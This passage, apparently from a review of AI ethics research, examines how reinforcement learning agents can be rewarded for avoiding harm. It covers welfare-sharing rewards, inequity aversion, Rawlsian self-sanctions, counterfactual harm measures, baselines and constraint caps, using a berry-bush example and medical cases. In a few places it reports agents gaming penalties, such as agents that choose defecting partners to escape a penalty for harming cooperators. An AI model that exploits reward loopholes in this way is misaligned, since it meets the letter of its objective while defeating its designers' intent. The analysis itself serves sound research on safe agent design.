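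Drives also stop once a need is met. If A's reward is its own berries minus *a* times B's shortfall below 2, emptying the bush earns 6 − 2*a* and taking 4 earns 4. A therefore takes 4 once *a* exceeds 1, and it never gives up berries to leave B with more than B needs. However, someone first has to find out that B needs 2 berries, and the result is the same as a penalty proportional to B's shortage, so the welfare view is now nearly the same as the written list.

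Inequity aversion uses the gap between agents instead of anyone's needs. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in 1999 to describe human behaviour, and researchers later gave it to learning agents. For two agents, A's reward becomes

A's berries − e × (how far A is behind B) − g × (how far A is ahead of B)

where e is often described as the weight of envy and g as the weight of guilt. Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. If A takes 6 it is 6 ahead and earns 6 − 6g, and if it takes 4 it is 2 ahead and earns 4 − 2g. A therefore prefers 4 once g exceeds 0.5, and continues to do so until g exceeds 1 + e, when it takes 2.

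The envy term can reward harm. If A has 2 berries and B has 4, A raises its reward from 2 − 2e to 2 by trampling two of B's berries. A designer who wants only restraint can set e to zero, but then the formula gives A no reason to object when B is greedy.

### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

The experiments above mostly pair a learning agent with others that don't learn or can't act. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained pairs of learners against each other, including pairs with different moral rewards. They used three games in which each player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. In the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

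A selfish agent learned from these payoffs. For the moral agents, a different reward replaced them entirely.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the round before, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (gap between the payoffs ÷ sum of the payoffs) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
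| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness, with kindness rescaled to a maximum of 1 |

The table contains two kinds of principle. The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on how both players fare. The deontological reward, named after duty-based ethics, depends on a norm of conditional cooperation rather than on welfare, so it is closer to an entry on a written list. Tennant and colleagues chose the figure 5 because it is about as large as the highest payoff in any of the games.

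Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. By the end, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with one another every time in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner exploited all four in every run. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for both, a selfish partner exploited them in just over half the runs and cooperated in over 40%.

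The payoffs explain the exploitation. When a utilitarian agent faces a player certain to defect, their combined payoff is 5 if the agent cooperates (1 for itself and 4 for the defector) and 4 if it defects. Its reward is therefore higher when it cooperates, even though the other player takes advantage. A deontological agent facing the same partner gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, and because the game's payoffs don't enter its reward, it has no incentive to protect its own payoff. Tennant and colleagues note that the inequity-averse agents of an earlier study had a similar weakness when they met other types of agent.

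The equality agent was harder to exploit but less cooperative. In half of the Prisoner's Dilemma runs, two equality agents ended up defecting against each other. Two defectors with 2 points each are as equal as two cooperators with 3 each, so the reward is 1 in either case. With longer training, these agents slowly came to cooperate.

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi tested the same rewards in groups of 16 agents that could choose their partners. They added four antisocial types, such as one that tries to minimise the total payoff and one that gets 5 points for every defection. Each group had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs of 30,000 episodes.

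Groups with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70% cooperation. Groups with a deontological majority reached about 60%, even though the deontological agents themselves cooperated nearly all the time. These agents lost points only for defecting against a cooperator, so they learned to avoid the penalty by choosing defectors as partners instead of the cooperators the norm was meant to protect, much as the Pong players avoided a penalty by not serving. Their partners then exploited them round after round, and the deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type.

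A selfish agent cooperated most, about 40% of the time, in a group that mostly cared about equality. Among utilitarians, it cooperated only about 10% of the time. Moral agents that always cooperate may therefore restrain a selfish agent less than agents that sometimes defect in response to defection. The researchers suggest combining moral and selfish rewards in one agent, which might make it harder to exploit, but neither study tests this. The researchers have also used rewards of this kind to fine-tune language models.

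### Agents that sanction themselves

A designer may want to reward or penalise an agent according to whether its action made things better or worse, without putting an exact number on anyone's welfare. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) do this in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* with a method called RAWL-E. It is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that where resources are unequal, a society should give priority to those who have least. A RAWL-E agent compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after its action. It adds a fixed bonus ξ to its reward if that well-being rose, subtracts ξ if it fell, and adds nothing if it stayed the same. The researchers call this a self-directed sanction, and compare the bonus to happiness at helping and the penalty to guilt.

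The written definition punishes an agent for making the worst-off worse off, but the experiments used a different rule. The agent got 0.4 for improving the minimum and lost 0.4 if it could have done so but did something else. This rule punishes the agent for failing to help, so it imposes a much more demanding duty than the written definition does.

Four agents on a grid gathered berries, which they could eat, carry or throw to each other. In one scenario, each agent could harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. Well-being was the number of days an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carried. Over 2,000 test episodes, the worst-off agent averaged 10.82 days in a RAWL-E society and 7.18 in a society of ordinary DQN agents. The RAWL-E society also had a lower Gini index of well-being (0.10 against 0.20, where 0 is perfect equality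 and 1 is the maximum) and higher total well-being (59.80 against 51.50). Its episodes lasted only slightly longer, at 48.19 steps against 47.36. The two societies did not differ statistically significantly in the total number of berries eaten or in the number eaten by the worst-off agent.

Those results are encouraging, but the self-sanction may not fully explain them. Both kinds of agent got a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. Woodgate and colleagues cut the RAWL-E agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8, to avoid simply giving them more reward. That also made throwing more attractive relative to eating. A third society with the lower rewards and no self-sanction would have separated the two effects.

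Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, extended the idea to several principles at once. Their method, PriENE, computes three quantities before and after each action, where uᵢ is the well-being of agent i:

- total welfare, Σ uᵢ
- minimum welfare, the lowest uᵢ
- inequality, Σ |uᵢ − average u|

Each principle produces a sanction that depends on whether its quantity improved, worsened or stayed the same. The agent adds the mean of the three sanctions to the reward from the environment. The researchers compared PriENE with societies that used one principle each, and with an egoistic society that used none, over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. Agents could collect only berries of their own colour, and some colours were more plentiful. The figures are mean numbers of berries, except the Gini index and episode length.

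| Measure | Egoistic | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Worst-off agent | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Best-off agent | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Steps survived | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

PriENE had the lowest inequality, but its 0.37 was barely below the egalitarian society's 0.38, and the paper reports no measure of spread or test of significance. The worst-off agent did better in the egalitarian society, with 3.23 against 2.81 in PriENE. PriENE seems to offer a compromise, with nearly the equality of the egalitarian society and nearly the total of the maximin one. These are preliminary results from a short paper.

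The table also shows that single principles can fall short of their own aims. Agents rewarded for raising the minimum left their worst-off member with 2.09 berries, almost the same as the egoists' 2.06. The utilitarian society had a lower total than the maximin society. An agent can get a bonus for every action that serves its principle while its society still does poorly by that principle, because a fixed bonus is the same for a trivial improvement as for a large one, and because no agent controls what the others do next.

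Taking the mean also lets sanctions from different principles cancel out. If an action raises the total, lowers the minimum and leaves inequality unchanged, the mean is zero when the positive and negative sanctions are the same size. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative that would be closer to a rule against harm, in which a negative sanction from any one principle makes the overall sanction negative. Others have proposed combining moral theories through voting.

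### One scale for harm and help

Critics can object that this approach rewards more than avoiding harm. "Do no harm" requires A only to leave B enough to live on. Including B's welfare in A's reward also encourages A to feed B, wait for B and carry B's wood, and if the coefficient on B's welfare is high enough, A gives up every berry on the bush. The reward does not separate non-maleficence from beneficence, and that one coefficient determines how much of each A learns.

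Some defenders would accept this and deny that the distinction matters, because B dies whether A lets it starve or takes its food. Others change the formula. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a version that caps V(s′) at V(s₀), the value in the initial state, so that the agent loses reward for making somebody worse off but gains none for making them better off. In the doll illustration, that agent leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would be worse for one of the others. Bussmann and colleagues suggest a "silver rule", under which the agent counts only the other agent's negative rewards.

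Neither change solves the berry bush problem. If B could have expected all 6 berries before A arrived, every berry A takes counts as a loss to B, and A again takes either 6 or none. Avoiding this requires a better reference point. Under the silver rule, B's berries are all positive rewards and its starvation has no reward value, so A takes 6. To prevent that, someone has to record starvation as a negative reward.

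A second complaint is that a reward based on the total lets one agent's gain offset harm to another. Suppose a third forager, C, is nearby, and A can take 2 berries that B needs and use them to find 3 for C. A's reward rises by 1 times the coefficient, even though B starves. In an illustration by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. When the acting agent's coefficient for the gardener is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence. The fence forces another agent, whose coefficient is a tenth as large, to take a longer route.

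Counting only the worst-off agent prevents the trade between B and C, since B's starvation sets the minimum. But it ignores everyone above the minimum, so A could take most of what a well-fed neighbour has without losing any reward, provided the neighbour doesn't become the worst-off. Capping each person's credit at V(s₀) is more protective, because C's gain can't cancel B's loss. Harm and help to the same person can still cancel, though, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the best policy may be to cause harmful side effects and then do "just enough good" to make up for them. Some people would think it fair if a robot broke your vase and left you the price of a new one, but compensation would be much harder to defend if the robot had broken your arm.

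### Knowing how others fare

All of these methods require information about other agents' welfare, which the simulator mostly provides in the experiments. RAWL-E agents observe everybody's well-being directly. The robot in the room with the cat can build its imagined state even when the cat is out of sight, which Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge "requires omniscience". Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't try to explain how an agent would obtain a realistic set of value functions.

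Knowing B's reward perfectly would not solve the problem of scale. If B's designer had counted each berry as 10 points instead of 1, A would give up the whole bush once the coefficient a passed 0.1, even though B was no hungrier. A designer can adjust the coefficient to correct this, but only by deciding how much one agent's points are worth in another's, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that suitable values may be hard to determine. The problem gets worse if B's owner can choose the scale and knows what A's reward contains.

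Several methods partly address the difficulty of estimating B's welfare. An agent can hold several guesses about B's welfare and use the worst-case form, but this makes it too cautious when one of the guesses is far-fetched. Bussmann and colleagues expect severe physical stress to be bad for most kinds of agent, while two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious, so an agent could project only the more widely shared rewards onto its neighbours. They also propose letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss, which would correct the estimate after the first injury.

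The most practical reply is that an agent needs this information mainly while it trains. A simulator can measure B's welfare to calculate the reward, and the finished policy runs without a reward. In a simple case, Yoshida and Man's food-passing agents with coupled drives learned to feed a partner whose energy they could not see. They handed over more food than their partner needed, which works when food is plentiful. At a bush with 6 berries, A would have to guess how many to leave.

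## Penalising only what leaves others worse off than a baseline

If a storm strips the berry bush and B starves, a starvation detector fires and a reward that includes B's welfare falls, even though A did nothing. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which many philosophers accept, A harms B only if B would have been better off had A acted differently. A designer who accepts this account penalises A for the difference its action made to B, whatever state B ends up in.

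A penalty that A can't avoid does little damage in training, because A loses the same points whatever it does. Outcome penalties are a bigger problem when two actions have equally good results but hurt different people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 patients in 100 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. With either treatment, 80 patients live and 20 die, so a reward for each survivor gives both treatments the same score.

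But everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would also have died without it, whereas 10 of the 20 people whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1 for this reason.

### Calculating counterfactual harm

To calculate counterfactual harm, a designer needs a causal model of the situation, a measure U of how well off the affected person is, and a default action to compare with. Leaving out the circumstances in which the agent acts, the formula of Richens and colleagues is

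h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

where a is the action the agent took, y is what happened, ā is the default action, and y* is something that might have happened under the default. P(y* | a, y) is the probability of y* given what actually happened. The formula takes each way things might have gone, works out how much better off the person would have been, and averages these losses. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out the cases in which the person would have been no better off. Those cases count towards a separate measure of benefit.

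If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. In the example, half of all patients would recover untreated and, independently, a fifth are fatally allergic to the drug used in Treatment 2, so Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain in welfare over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For Treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for Treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected welfare is therefore willing to harm one person in order to give somebody else an equal benefit. To change this, they give the agent the objective

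U − λh

where λ, the harm aversion, is a penalty weight. Treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but Treatment 2 now scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any λ above zero chooses Treatment 1. In general, the agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit.

Harm aversion also differs from caution. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant penalised for variance either rescales the investment or cancels it, depending on the weight of the penalty. It never makes the trade, even though the trade can only leave Alice better off, because its objective penalises it for market fluctuations as if it had caused them.

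A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone makes the trade only if λ is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies her stake by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. So even the right formula can produce reckless behaviour if the weight λ is too low.

### Why no score on outcomes is enough

A designer could get the same result more simply for these two treatments by subtracting extra points for any death that follows Treatment 2. However, Richens and colleagues prove that no reward based only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome will avoid needless harm in every environment the agent might move to.

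Two imaginary hospitals, each with two drugs, X and Y, illustrate the argument. In both hospitals, 50 patients in 100 recover without treatment, 80 survive on X and 80 survive on Y. In the first hospital, the 20 who die on X would have died anyway, while the 20 who die on Y would have recovered untreated. In the second, it is the other way round.

The average reward for using a drug depends only on how often patients survive on it, so each drug earns the same average reward in both hospitals. If the reward favours X, the agent does needless harm in the second hospital, and if it favours Y, the agent does needless harm in the first. If the two drugs score the same, the reward doesn't steer the agent away from the harmful one. Retraining the agent after it moves doesn't help, because the reward and survival rates are the same.

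The theorem requires only that the person's welfare depends on how things turn out and not just on which action the agent takes. It shows that a harmful change of environment exists, but not that one is likely. The proof also compares two actions other than the default. An agent that always took the default would do no harm by this definition, although in the hospitals it would let half the patients die.

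Because the two hospitals have the same survival rates, the harm-averse agent can't learn from those rates which drug is harmful. It needs a causal model, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to be available in complex settings. They suggest using an upper limit on harm instead. The share of patients a drug harms can't exceed the share who would recover untreated or the share who die on the drug, whichever is smaller. In both hospitals that limit is 20% for both X and Y, so the agent won't underestimate the harm but still won't know which drug to use.

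Simulated environments largely avoid this problem. Richens and colleagues point out that a simulator's random events are known, so a designer can replay an episode with the same events and a different action. In the bush example, this means rerunning the day without A and counting what B eats.

Richens and colleagues also tested how much harm aversion reduces a treatment's benefit, using a published model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. The model predicts from randomised trial data how much symptoms improve at each dose. They defined harm as having worse symptoms than with no drug. The dose with the best average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Doses slightly below 19.3 mg could cut expected harm by 50% for a 0.2% loss of average improvement, or by 90% for a 2.0% loss.

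These percentages are less striking in absolute terms. With the model's published parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10 points. The measure also leaves out side effects, and it relies on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug, which no trial can observe directly. The result is good evidence that the last bit of average benefit can come with a disproportionate increase in harm, but weak evidence about how to prescribe the drug.

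The same model gives a concrete case of the theorem. An agent that penalises variance happens to choose lower, less harmful doses in the original model. Richens and colleagues changed the model so that outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and higher doses reduce that variation. In the changed model, this agent chooses a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average result.

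### A default level of welfare

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also treats harm as a comparison, but uses a default utility instead of a default action. Someone is harmed only if their welfare falls below that default, the agent's action caused this outcome, and some alternative would have led to a better one.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives the amount of harm as

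max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the person's actual welfare, u′ is their welfare in the better outcome, and d is the default. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest of these values.

Their example is a restaurant bill of $100, where a tip of $20 is customary. They measure the waiter's welfare as the tip divided by 100, so the baseline d is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and tips all of it, she doesn't harm the waiter, because she could not have done better. If she tips only $1 of the $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm. An agent that only avoided harm could therefore stop at $20, while one that maximised the waiter's welfare would tip all $30.

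Their account of causation is also more elaborate, because it allows some facts to stay as they actually were while others change. In one of their cases, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have attacked the camp and killed everyone in it. By a simple comparison, the bombing did no harm, because the refugees would have died without it. But if we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not attack, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them, as most people would expect.

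Richens and colleagues argue that this flexibility leads the definition to classify some harmless choices as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank has a duty to save him if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier, who would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

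They also object to the default utility itself. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve feels sorry for him and gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had at the start, he ends up at the default, so the theft counts as harmless. To count the full theft as harm, the default would have to rise with the amount Alice stole, which is hard to justify.

Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample, using the two treatments. If no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, so doing nothing would be better than Treatment 2, even though Treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%. They would make being cured the default, since such good treatments exist. On their analysis, Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die on it and four-fifths of those would have lived on Treatment 2.

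This objection is decisive against an agent that only minimises harm, but its force against the objective U − λh depends on the weight λ. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent leaves patients untreated only if λ is above 3 and Treatment 1 is unavailable. Weights that high are plausible, since Richens and colleagues used 10 and 100 for the drug doses. They reply that the default action is only a point of comparison and that choosing it as the default doesn't imply it is morally right. A designer could, for example, compare Treatment 2 with the standard treatment instead. This answers the logical objection, but the designer still has to choose a suitable default.

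The simpler definition is more practical for training. Beckers and colleagues prove that calculating harm under their definition can take impossibly long when there are many variables. They expect most real cases to involve few variables, and note that the calculation becomes much easier without the option of holding facts fixed. Richens and colleagues answer that even their small dose model has a continuous range of actions, so nobody could check every alternative.

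### Counterfactual harm in learning agents

Richens and colleagues sketch how a reinforcement learning agent could use their measure. At each step, if the affected person would have been better off under the default action, the agent's reward falls by λ times how much worse off that person is. Ordinary training methods can then maximise the total reward.

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) brought counterfactual harm into safe reinforcement learning by limiting the harm a learned policy could do relative to a safe default policy. If an agent starts where breaking a safety rule is unavoidable, it isn't blamed for a violation that would also have happened under the default policy.

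Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to medical records. Their reward at each step is

outcome − β × harm rate

where β is a penalty weight. The harm rate is the probability that a patient in this state would do worse under the chosen treatment than under a reference treatment. In their introductory example, four patients each get either surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times has the highest total outcome, 30, and harms patients in half of the cases. Surgery the first time and medication the second has a total of 29 and harms patients in a quarter of the cases.

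The method first estimates the harm rate for every entry in the records and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then learns a policy from the adjusted records using fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm. Because the penalty changes only the recorded outcomes, the same adjustment could work with other learning algorithms.

The first stage has to get around the fact that records show how each patient did on one treatment and never on the alternative. Li and colleagues assume that a patient's outcomes under the two treatments follow a joint normal distribution, which gives

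harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / σ), with σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′

Here r and r′ are the average outcomes under the chosen and reference treatments, s and s′ are the standard deviations of those outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes for the same patient. Suppose the chosen treatment is 2 points better on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then about 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. We can't tell from the records which value of ρ is correct, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several.

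They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over 60 months. The agent could choose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The table shows the results with ρ = 0.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Treatments in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
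| Random | 3.360 | 0.339 |

With β = 3, the harm rate fell by more than half, and the average outcome fell by about 12%. Li and colleagues call the harm-aware outcomes comparable to those of the policy that ignores harm. That is generous, since outcomes fell by 6% to 19% across the values of β and ρ they tried. Every harm-aware policy still did much better than the recorded treatments on both measures.

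The harm rates in the table are also estimates. Li and colleagues never observed what would have happened to the same patients on the reference treatment, and they used their model of the harm rate both to train the policy and to score it. The results show that an agent can learn to reduce estimated harm with a moderate loss in performance, but not that the estimates are right.

A harm rate also counts a small loss the same as a fatal one. Li and colleagues offer a version that uses the size of the loss instead, which would suit the berry bush example better because B can lose one berry or six.

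### Three baselines at the bush

In the medical examples, the agent's task is to help the person it might harm, but at the bush, A has its own task. A's reward therefore becomes its own berries minus b times the harm to B, where b is the penalty weight. The harm is the number of berries by which B falls short of its baseline. The table compares three baselines.

| Berries A takes | B's baseline is 6 (A is absent) | B's baseline is 3 (an equal share) | B's baseline is 2 (its need) |
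|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 − 2b | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 − 4b | 4 − b | 4 |
| 6 | 6 − 6b | 6 − 3b | 6 − 2b |

If the baseline is what B would have eaten if A were absent, then A takes all 6 when b is below 1 and none when b is above 1. Adding a share of B's welfare to A's reward gave the same all-or-nothing result.

If the baseline is an equal share of 3, A takes 6 when b is below 1, 4 when b is between 1 and 2, and 2 when b is above 2. At the highest weights, B gets more than an equal share only because A has to take an even number.

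If the baseline is B's need, A takes 4 for any b above 1. Setting the default utility of Beckers and colleagues to d = 2 gives the same result. An ordinary penalty on B's shortage does too, as long as only A can cause the shortage. If a storm had already stripped the bush, the ordinary penalty would still apply, but A would count as harmless under a comparison with what it could have done for B at the bush.

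All three columns use the same formula and the same facts, so their results differ only because of the baseline. Someone who thinks the bush belongs to B will favour 6, someone who thinks A and B have equal claims will favour 3, and someone who thinks A may take anything B can survive without will favour 2. Because they disagree about what B is entitled to, better causal models can't settle which baseline to use.

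Beckers and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. A patient can take medication that keeps her stable at a welfare of 0.5, or have surgery that either cures her (a welfare of 1) or kills her (a welfare of 0). Suppose the risk of death is 1%. If the default is full health, medication causes 0.5 harm and surgery causes an expected 0.01, so an agent that minimises harm recommends surgery. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery causes an expected 0.005, so the agent recommends medication, however small the risk of death.

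They consider it an advantage that their definition makes such disagreements explicit. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may agree on every fact but have different defaults in mind. Stating the default does make the disagreement easier to discuss. But a training run requires a single number for the default, so whoever supplies that number takes a side in the dispute.

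### Harm by omission

The choice of baseline also determines whether an agent can do harm by failing to help. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, Bob is worse off than if she had. Richens and colleagues argue that she doesn't harm him, because she has no duty to give him the clubs and so the natural baseline is that she keeps them. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the natural baseline is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms her patient, while a bystander who doesn't treat a sick stranger only fails to benefit him.

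This lets designers separate non-maleficence from beneficence, which they could not do by adding a share of B's welfare to A's reward. Suppose A has a store of berries and B is starving. If A's default is to keep its store, A can eat in front of B without penalty. If the designer thinks A has a duty to share, sharing becomes the default, and A loses points for eating alone. The default action therefore encodes the rule about duties, which someone reading only the penalty might miss.

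A default utility makes it harder to keep the duties apart. Beckers and colleagues compare an action with every available alternative, and they accept that not acting can be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. If d is 2 and B starves, A's failure to share can count as harm even if A played no part in the shortage. Richens and colleagues make this point with another version of the golf clubs example. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice doesn't know this and keeps her clubs. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, she harms Bob, provided the default is high enough for Eve's robbery to count as harm too.

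Some people would welcome a duty to rescue in machines. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. His family compares this outcome with what would have happened under a human doctor, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. The system's designer has to choose between these baselines when training it, before it is used on patients.

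### What doing nothing means

Research on side effects often uses inaction as the baseline. To keep an agent from resisting changes that others make, Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as a robot standing still. They also saw that doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops, so stopping is not always passive.

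Beckers and colleagues' example of a self-driving car raises the same issue. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Its rules allow an alerted driver 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and injures him. Had it done nothing, the crash would have injured Bob much more severely, so the car helped him relative to a baseline of inaction. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the baseline is alerting him, the car harmed him.

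The designer also has to decide when the baseline's inaction begins. Suppose hail would have destroyed all 6 berries, but A covers the bush in time. If the baseline is a world in which A did nothing from the start, B would have had no berries, so A can eat all 6 without penalty. If the baseline starts after A covers the bush, eating all 6 leaves B with 6 fewer. Some people would say that A has earned the berries it saved, and others that saving B's food doesn't give A a right to it.

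Resetting the baseline at every step creates a different problem, because harm that arrives later can go unpenalised. In the step-by-step version that Richens and colleagues sketch, each penalty compares only the immediate rewards under the two actions. Li and colleagues' harm rate also covers only the outcome of the current step. If A breaks a branch off the bush today, B eats just as much today, so there is no penalty. Next year the bush has fewer berries, but the comparison then starts from the broken bush, so A again incurs no penalty. A designer could fix this by comparing forecasts of everything B will eat from now on, but this would again require a good value function for B, which was already a problem for rewards based on B's welfare.

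### When other agents would have acted differently

A's baseline often depends on what another agent would have done. Suppose a third forager, C, passes the bush after A and before B, and C eats whatever it finds. If A takes all 6 berries, B gets nothing, but B would also have got nothing if A had taken none, because C would have eaten them. On a simple comparison, A's harm to B is therefore zero.

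Richens and colleagues discuss the same problem using an example with two thieves. Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have. Richens and colleagues count Alice's theft as harm by calculating what they call path-specific harm, which holds Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did. Eve did not rob Bob, so he would have kept his clubs without Alice's theft. At the bush, C actually ate nothing because nothing was left. Holding that fixed, B would have had 6 berries without A, so A's harm is 6.

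This correction isn't always right. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach him, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, but many people think Alice harms Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, one that includes Alice's effect on Eve and one that leaves it out, and that the person using the formula has to choose between them. In a training program, someone would have to make that choice in advance for every kind of situation that might arise.

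If C is also learning, the baseline changes during training. Early on, C may wander past the bush without eating the berries, so the simple comparison penalises A for emptying it. Once C has learned to eat everything it finds, A can empty the bush without penalty, even though B goes just as hungry as before. And if A always empties the bush, C never finds a full one and has hardly any chance to learn restraint there, so A continues to avoid the penalty.

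The experiments described so far don't test this. Richens and colleagues say their definitions can extend to several agents, but they focus on single actions by one agent. Li and colleagues' patients don't learn policies of their own. In a simulator, a designer could replay each episode without A and let C respond with its current policy, but this would take a lot of extra computation, and the baseline would change as C learns.

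A designer could instead fix C's behaviour in the comparison, for example by assuming that C would take 2 berries and leave 4 for B. A's penalty would then stay the same throughout training, and A would no longer escape it because C was greedy too. But A would also lose points for taking food that C would really have eaten before B arrived. And if both foragers take berries, the designer still has to divide the harm between them.

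## Treating harm as forbidden instead of priced

Listing harmful events, rewarding A for B's welfare and comparing B with a baseline all produce a number that training combines with A's task reward, and a large enough task reward can outweigh that number. Critics therefore say that a harm penalty does not forbid harm, because an agent will cause it whenever a violation earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

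At the bush, a penalty above 2 protects B as long as a berry is worth 1 to A. If A's owner finds a buyer and a berry becomes worth 10, taking all 6 berries earns A 20 more than taking 4, and a penalty of 3 no longer changes what A does. The designer has to notice the change and raise the penalty above 20. A prohibition on starving B removes the option of taking 6, so A takes 4 at either value and the designer doesn't have to adjust anything.

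In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) shares Pihlakas's objection to setting fixed penalties against an unlimited task reward. The alternative is a non-compensatory rule, under which no amount of task reward makes up for a violation. Researchers have built such rules in several ways, some much stricter than others.

### A cap on expected violations

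The mildest change is to set the amount of harm instead of its price. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use the standard form, in which the agent maximises its expected task reward subject to

E[C] ≤ d

where C is the number of violations in an episode (one complete run of the task) and d is the cap. To train the agent, the program subtracts λ for each violation and keeps adjusting λ:

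λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d)

Here Ĉ is the average number of violations in recent episodes, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If Ĉ is over the cap, λ rises, up to a maximum that the designer chooses. If Ĉ is under the cap, λ falls, but never below 0.

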